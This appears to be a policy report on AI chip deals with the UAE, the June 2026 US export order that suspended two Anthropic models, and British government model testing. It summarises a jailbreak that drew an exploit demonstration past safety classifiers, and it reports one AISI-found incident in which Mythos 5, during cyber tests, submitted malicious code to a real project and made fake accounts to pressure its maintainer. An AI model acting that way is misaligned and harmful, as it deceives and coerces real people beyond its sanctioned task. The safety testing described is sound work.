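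In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. They released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purportedly showed the site. The cluster's location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

Six people told Reuters that by September Emirati authorities were revising the plan for the whole campus. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. The authorities were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. They were also discussing missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first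 phase was to continue at its existing site, with some added protection against air attack.

G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. That reply doesn't contradict the report, and Khazna completed the first two buildings on the original site. OpenAI said it was making good progress on infrastructure. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how it would affect cost and timing, so the dispersed design is credibly reported but not decided.

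If the UAE spreads out the remaining 4 gigawatts, the project will suit inference even better, since a training run needs its chips close together. A few dispersed sites of a gigawatt each could still train frontier models, but training them across dozens of small sites would be difficult.

The war also weakens any threat the UAE might make to withhold capacity, because a developer with a cluster in range of Iranian missiles has good reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere.

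### What the UAE gave and what it received

| Side | Item | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave | Investment in the United States | A pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years; a dollar invested for each dollar of chips shipped |
| Gave | Distance from China | Reduced AI ties, including G42's promise to unwind its ties with Huawei |
| Gave | Security conditions | Checks on who uses the computing, safeguards against diversion of chips, reporting to the US government |
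| Received | Chips | Up to 500,000 a year in the plan; 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no licence requirement for approved companies from July 2026 |
| Received | OpenAI services | Models on chips inside the UAE; a five-year agreement for government, business and education |
| Received | A place in later negotiations | Trusted-partner export status; favourable review for the state-backed investor MGX; a possible share in OpenAI's next financing round |

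The UAE may never invest the full $1.4 trillion it pledged. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output of some $540 billion, and the government has not broken it down into specific projects. The matching rule is more concrete, because US officials tied the timing of licences to it. Under that rule, the chips and servers for all of Stargate UAE would require tens of billions of dollars of investment in the United States.

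The UAE keeps the assets it invests in and whatever they earn, so the cost of investing is the difference between that return and the return on the best alternative, which might be small. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) presents the spending on American data centres, chip factories and critical minerals as the UAE's own long-term strategy. A country without large sovereign funds could not have made the same offer, however much land and electricity it had.

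The concession over China is harder to value. Huawei's small offer suggests that the UAE gave up little computing in 2025, but the country also gave up the option of playing one supplier against the other later, when Chinese chips may be better and more plentiful. Some of the separation from China may be in name only, given where G42's Chinese investments reportedly went.

The clearest evidence on what brought the chips comes from July 2026. That month the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for AI chips and servers going to the Emirati government and approved companies. The list includes G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American firms in the country such as Amazon and xAI. As Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports, the department's explanation began with decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies and said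 that the UAE had "played a key role" in the war. It then mentioned trade and Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. (That is nearly twice the UAE's annual output, so the figure presumably includes share portfolios or pledges.)

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE also became the first Arab country in group A:5, a US export category for trusted partners. Most of the group's members are American allies with no AI campus close to this size. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the UAE's admission as a reward for military help.

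Between November 2025 and July 2026, the campus had no running capacity, while the UAE's military value to Washington rose sharply. Alignment with Washington therefore probably did more than hosting to win the July rule. The official explanation may not give the full motive, though. The rule promised favourable review of chip applications that involve MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

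Hosting probably contributed to the first agreement. Washington wanted American data centres in the region before Chinese ones, and the UAE offered a site, power and a builder for 5 gigawatts of them. Without a project of that size, nobody would have had a reason to discuss 500,000 chips a year. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider policy of "compute diplomacy", in which the United States uses access to computing to strengthen its alliances. But the site, the investment pledge and the promises about China were part of one package, so the May agreement alone cannot show how much each contributed.

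Saudi Arabia offers a partial comparison. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, received approval on the same day as G42, for the same 35,000 chips and under similar conditions. Its best-known project at the time was a data centre of about 500 megawatts with xAI as first customer, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. That is a tenth of the size of the Abu Dhabi campus, though HUMAIN had larger ambitions, including about 600,000 Nvidia chips across its projects, some 17 times the number approved. If the number of chips had depended on the size of the planned site, G42 should have received more, so the equal figures look more like a standard first instalment for two friendly governments. In July 2026 the UAE moved ahead of Saudi Arabia, and Washington's stated reasons were mostly about Iran.

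Income is the gain that hosting is most likely to bring. G42 is building the campus and probably owns at least some of the chips, so the UAE can earn rent and fees for computing time as well as the taxes and power sales that an ordinary host collects. Those earnings won't begin until the first buildings start operating, and the UAE will have to subtract the cost of air defences and hardened buildings from them.

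### OpenAI's models in the UAE

OpenAI promised in 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The promise added little in itself, since people there could already use ChatGPT. The more substantial agreements came on 2 November 2026, when the crown prince of Abu Dhabi met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and watched the signing of four deals, according to the state news agency's account in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

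ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign investors, will use them to analyse investments and risks. The Abu Dhabi government is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to check applications for permits and certificates, though officials still make the final decisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that a pilot is already running on food imports. The remaining deal is a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread the models through government, business and schools.

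The permit system and ADNOC's deployment both rely on chips inside the UAE. Those chips cannot be at the new campus, which was not yet operating when the parties signed. So the UAE obtained local service from OpenAI by using smaller data centres it already had.

One benefit of hosting inference is local service, which few places have. OpenAI's undated help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists only the United States, Europe and the UAE as regions where business customers can have their content processed on local chips. In Japan, India and the United Kingdom, customers can only have their stored data kept in the country. But the page lists restrictions for the UAE that it does not list for the other two regions. The UAE service offers only one model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since followed with stronger ones, and it lacks image generation and some other features.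 Unless OpenAI has widened the choice since, an Emirati ministry that wants its newest model must have its content processed abroad. Even when the chips are local, some steps, such as logging users in and routing their requests, may also happen outside the country.

The November agreements provide somewhat stronger access than ordinary paid use because they include a five-year term with Inception42. The state news agency did not mention guaranteed capacity, a remedy if OpenAI stops the service, or any transfer of weights. Investment from the region may matter as much as the contracts. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A shareholder may get management's attention when supplies are short, but it cannot exempt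 the company from US law.

The same limit applies to Anthropic's models, which Microsoft was offering from its Emirati chips in late 2025. Hosting chips in the UAE did not by itself protect access during the June 2026 shutdown, because the US order bound the developer. The UAE would have needed an exemption from the US government to keep the two models that Anthropic switched off.

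## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for all customers, including Americans. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The shutdown is also the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether hosting data centres protects a country's access to models.

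### Nineteen days without Fable

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable, the public version. These are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

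Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

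| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow | Back for those US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

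Foreign customers lost Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks but kept access to its older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, publicly gave the government's side. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

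Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The statement did not address the alleged refusal. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, no developer could release a new one.

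Anthropic then strengthened its argument with two weeks of testing. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot in Beijing. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, judged that the government had overstated the increase in risk. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

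The Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was still fighting that in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking ability. It is hard to say how much this hostility contributed. The cause made little difference to foreign customers, who had lost the service because of a dispute between Washington and an American company.

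### Why the order fell on every user

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, whereas the bureau normally changes export rules by publishing them, sometimes after a period for public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

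Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published four days later. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations count as a foreign person anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any entity not incorporated in the United States.

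That definition made a partial shutdown difficult. Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa would still have had access, in violation of the order. An address, a payment card or a company email account does not show citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it shut out everyone. Reddie adds that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has described how Anthropic could have separated its users by nationality that evening.

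### Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

A customer abroad who uses Fable receives the model's answers but not its weights. US law is unsettled on whether the provider has exported anything, and Rozenshtein approaches the question by asking what the government was trying to control.

The weights fit export control law best. They are a definite piece of technology, and under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a control on the weights would mainly bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from access to them, including some whose help the company would need to fix the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary customers.

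The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help make.

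The letter depended on the broadest theory, which is that access itself is the export. Rozenshtein doubts this theory because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover such use. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had taken the narrower view in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

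Commerce might answer that access can amount to handing over the technology, since a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of it. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make model access a controlled release, citing the treatment of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

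Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns diversion to military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about diversion a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

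Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, with the legal question still open. Doubts about the order's legality did not help customers in the meantime, because Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, as almost any company facing export penalties would.

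The arguments against the order are also weaker when the model runs abroad. A customer in Stockholm who uses a model running on chips in Virginia receives only answers. To serve that customer from chips in Stockholm, the provider must first send the weights to Sweden, which is an export in the ordinary sense. A country that insists on local inference therefore depends on the transaction that the US government has the strongest legal claim to control.

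### Who regained access first

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners", which he listed in an annex, to use Mythos. Reddie, citing press reports, describes these partners as major US firms and government agencies. Anthropic described those it could now serve as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos, while the French government could not. The first letter had been based entirely on individuals' nationality, but for these users the government now relied on their employer.

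The second letter did not mention Fable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day in every country Anthropic serves.

Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos were in a worse position. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, possibly in its earlier preview version, so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) lists health, communications, power and water among their sectors. The formal licence requirement ended with the controls, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which further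 domestic and international partners could have Mythos 5.

### Local chips did not preserve access

Fable ran abroad before the shutdown. AWS's model documentation page, *Claude Fable 5*, distinguishes services by where Amazon processes a request.

| Service | Where customers could get it | What Amazon promised about location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-region | Northern Virginia and Stockholm | Processing stays in that one region |
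| Geographic | Those two, plus sites in the US, Canada and Europe, including Frankfurt, Dublin, Paris and London | Processing stays within a wider area, such as the EU |
| Global | All of these and many more, including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore | None |

The Stockholm entry means that Amazon had the weights on chips in Sweden, since it could not otherwise have kept a request inside the region. Reddie's statement that the weights never leave US territory therefore can't be true of Fable. A Swedish company could use the model without its data leaving the country, but it lost access along with everyone else. The order made no exception for the location of a data centre, and the chips, the service and the weights all belonged to companies under US law. Because Anthropic restored its own services first, a customer who used Fable through Amazon in Stockholm waited slightly longer than one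 who used Anthropic's app.

A local legal entity did not help either. According to its technical report on the two models, Anthropic provides its models in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary. Under the US definition, a company incorporated in Ireland is itself a foreign person.

This is good evidence about one common form of "sovereign" service, in which an American company runs an American model on local chips. The arrangement kept data in the country but gave no protection against action by the US government. National control of the weights would have changed the situation, although the US government might still have claimed legal authority to restrict their transfer.

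### Where Anthropic trained the models

Anthropic did not say in its statements on the shutdown where it trained Fable and Mythos, but the evidence suggests it was in the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon its primary training provider and committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years. The expansion in Asia and Europe under the same agreement was for inference.

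Amazon's main cluster for Anthropic, Project Rainier, is spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of its chips were doing inference in late 2025. OODA Loop reports that Amazon built the Indiana site, at New Carlisle, exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that by October 2026 the site had the equivalent of 818,000 H100s and just over a gigawatt of computing power. Because Amazon is only the "primary" provider, part of the work may have taken place elsewhere, but there is no sign that any foreign country hosted a substantial share of it.

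The shutdown shows that local inference, a local subsidiary and an alliance with the United States were not enough to protect a country's access. Britain lost Fable like everyone else, although British government testers had helped to examine the model's safeguards before its release. The shutdown cannot show whether hosting the training would have protected access, because no country was in that position.

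The terms of the order suggest that a country hosting the training would have had no legal exemption and could only have hoped for a political one. Lutnick's letter applied to named models from an American developer and to foreign users. If Anthropic had trained Fable in Norway, the model would still have come from an American developer, and Norwegians would still have been foreign users.

A country that hosts training can put pressure on a developer mainly by threatening its future computing. In June, Anthropic already wanted the order lifted, so the host would have needed to sway the US government by hurting a company that parts of that government were also trying to punish. A threat to Amazon's sites might have influenced the government more. But nobody made such a threat, and the shutdown ended before a slow dispute over permits or power could have had much effect. An order that lasted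 a year would better test a host's bargaining power.

### The G7 and the idea of trusted partners

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" by the difference in treatment. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also promised more money for France's AI industry in case cooperation failed.

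The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), and expected progress within weeks. Nine days later, Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners", but for a list of American organisations.

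Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to shared technology and connected financial systems. Europe had dozens of American-run cloud regions at the time, but in these accounts neither leader cited them as a reason for Washington to give way. The scheme's proposed purpose, cyber defence, also gives no special claim to a country with large data centres, because a hospital network in a country without any has the same need to find its weak points.

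### Canada's data centres and the risk to investors

Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, argued that Washington's ability to shut off AI models was now an investment risk for Canadian provinces betting on data centres.

The size of that risk depends on what the chips are used for. The June order stopped two models for less than three weeks and left all of Anthropic's others running, so a cloud company could keep using its machines for older models or other developers' work. The site's owner would still collect rent and the province would still sell electricity. A longer order that covered all of a developer's models would be more serious, particularly for a site with a single tenant. Canada's position in June was also weak because Amazon offered Fable to customers of its two Canadian regions only through the geographic and global services, so nothing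 guaranteed that the model ran on Canadian chips.

### Whether lost business will restrain Washington

Macron's warning has supporters in the United States. The Trump administration runs a programme to promote exports of American AI, but Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the order showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government" (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Ten days later, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that experts thought improvised decisions about access were hurting American sales while Chinese models spread. CEPA said foreign doubts about American reliability were justified.

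If customers leave after each order, American companies lose revenue they need for the next generation of models, and Washington loses influence over the countries that have switched. The government therefore has reason to use the power rarely, and the speed of the settlement is consistent with this. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick resolution because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole US industry.

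The record only partly supports this argument. The government issued the order three days after a major release, despite the prospect of lost sales and while its own export programme was under way. It is also unclear whether that prospect led the government to end the order. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier and promised closer cooperation, so the government could say it had got what it wanted. On the day the government eased the Mythos controls, OpenAI restricted its next model at the government's request. Commercial pressure may shorten such orders, but the June shutdown gives little reason to think it prevents them.

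A customer that loses access to a model also needs a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released a month after the shutdown. On 41 tests that required a model to exploit recent flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code. The strongest closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the full advantage. But for a government that wants a model to test its own defences, K3 was a considerably weaker substitute.

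### The rules since June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to government agencies before release. CEPA says the review period is 30 days and argues that the export controls turned this voluntary review into required oversight.

Later events support CEPA's argument. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to assign staff to work with the government's testers, provide computing time for their research, and warn quickly of serious jailbreaks. Neither company needed a licence for any of this, but a developer that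 has seen Fable withdrawn has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for a delay or a shorter list of customers. Foreign users are likely to get models later as a result, with no published decision to challenge.

Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a procedure for doing so.

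The published rules now cover less than they did then. On 19 November 2026 the government formally rescinded the January 2025 framework and removed its entry for model weights, according to a column by the company TIMEWELL (2026). The Commerce Department could send another is-informed letter to stop foreign use of a model again. Mayer Brown suggests that it could instead define the models of concern in a temporary category of the control list, which would at least let every developer know which models were covered.

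Woodward and Rogoyski call access to frontier models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and control their own inference. The experience in Stockholm shows that local chips alone would not give a country that control. The guarantees would have to come from the US government, since a developer's promise does not bind its home government.

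## The United Kingdom: early access by agreement

Britain is a good test of whether a country needs to host training to get access to advanced models. It has little computing power by frontier standards, yet its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has examined leading American models before or around their release. If such access were dependable, a government could avoid the cost of a gigawatt campus, but in September 2026 Britain lost part of its access for several weeks.

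### Training and computing power in Britain

Many of the people who design frontier models work in Britain because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in several data centres. It does not publish their locations, but most of its computing capacity is in the United States, so most of the training probably happens there.

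DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American. The June 2026 order at first barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the two models it named. The terms of a similar order on Gemini would bar British engineers in London from accessing a model they had helped build, until the US government exempted them.

Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about half of one per cent of the computing power at Abilene. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, the whole machine would need

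10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 46 million seconds,

or almost a year and a half, to reach the training threshold in the rescinded US rule. Commercial clouds in Britain have more chips, including those in London on which Amazon could run Fable 5. But the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute, and Britain shares the rest with every other country.

### How the institute obtains models

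The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after the first international AI safety summit, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The article also cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

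Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These are statements of intent, so a developer can stop submitting models to the institute without breaking a contract. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* describes the company's memorandum as being about Britain's infrastructure priorities and faster adoption of AI.

Developers cooperate because they get something useful in return. The institute builds its own simulated networks and has staff who know how to attack them. As part of the government, it can also draw on what British intelligence agencies know about real attackers, much of it secret. It publishes many of its results, so a company accused of recklessness can point to findings from outside the company.

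Cooperation also has risks for a developer. In July 2026 the institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No one was harmed, and the institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring of models, but a developer might reasonably consider the incident before giving the institute a more capable model.

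The institute's American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In April 2024, when CAISI had a different name, the two agreed to work together on tests. The agreement gives the institute a second connection to American developers, through a US agency that has its own reasons to want British help.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two bodies' assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a good example of that work, although it required no privileged access to the model. Moonshot, its Chinese developer, had already announced that it would publish the weights. The company released the model on 16 July, and the testers reported on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

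UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. The easier milestones include making the software crash. The hardest is running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never managed this, but its overall score of 32 per cent beat the 24 per cent of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at this kind of work.

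The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each of ten attempts.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
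| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

A model whose true success rate was anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent could plausibly succeed once in ten attempts. The average step reached is better evidence, and it agrees with the ExploitBench result that K3 was well behind the American models. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, an attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had put in a route for the attack to follow.

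K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers' privileged access was to the American models they compared K3 with, which they ran with safeguards off. Without that access, the British government could have measured K3 but would not have known how far it was behind the best models.

### A closed American model without its safeguards

On 1 December 2026 the institute published tests of three closed OpenAI models on a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose designers had considered the likely threats, reviewed the design for security and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a route they did not know about. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. The institute again disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

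The test gave Britain information it could not have obtained from K3 or a paid OpenAI account. The information is directly useful to anyone who defends government networks. But Britain still had only early use, since the institute ran OpenAI's models on OpenAI's terms.

### Testing and commercial access in June

British companies, hospitals and ministries pay for American models as customers elsewhere do, and the institute's agreements do not improve their access. They lost Fable 5 along with everyone else in the June shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

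The institute had done its pre-release work on Fable's safeguards before the order came. As written, the order covered the institute's staff, and the exemptions of 26 June did not include them. To keep using either model in those weeks, the institute would have needed a separate licence. It was certainly dealing with Mythos 5 by late July, since that is when it discovered the incident with the fake accounts.

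The UK government may soon need commercial access to frontier models as well as access for testing. It plans to use frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from cyberattacks, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A department that uses an American model for this will need it every day, which a testing agreement does not provide. Another order like the one in June could remove part of the department's defences overnight.

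### Six weeks in the autumn

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could have the model for now and it was working with the US government to widen access.

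At launch, the restriction also kept Mythos 5.1 from the EU's AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute, so Britain's years of testing had given it no advantage over them in getting the model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, a legal power Britain lacks. But the power applies only to models offered in the EU, so a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of that market. The UAE's campus gave it no better claim to Mythos 5.1 than countries without a campus had.

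On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

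The policy did not stop all British testing. Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. American testers may have already finished testing Astra, or the White House may have applied its rule more strictly to some models than to others. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but once the request became public, the US government seemed the more likely source of the restriction.

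The White House then allowed American developers to give the institute early access again, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report of 11 October. Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

The restored access also covered models from Google DeepMind, in Butcher's account. If that is right, a British government body needed a decision in Washington before it could test models from a developer with its headquarters in London. (The earlier reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.)

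Britain recovered its position less than three weeks after the request became public, without offering a site or threatening one. This is evidence that its expertise and diplomats are valuable. But it had lost access just as quickly, through a request that the companies had no legal duty to follow. The institute can still use a model as a customer once it is on sale, but only with the safeguards on, and too late for the developer to fix a flaw before release.

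### The technology agreement and Stargate UK

Britain has also tried to attract AI data centres. In September 2025 it signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards and efforts to promote exports of data centres and models. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and other companies announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure.

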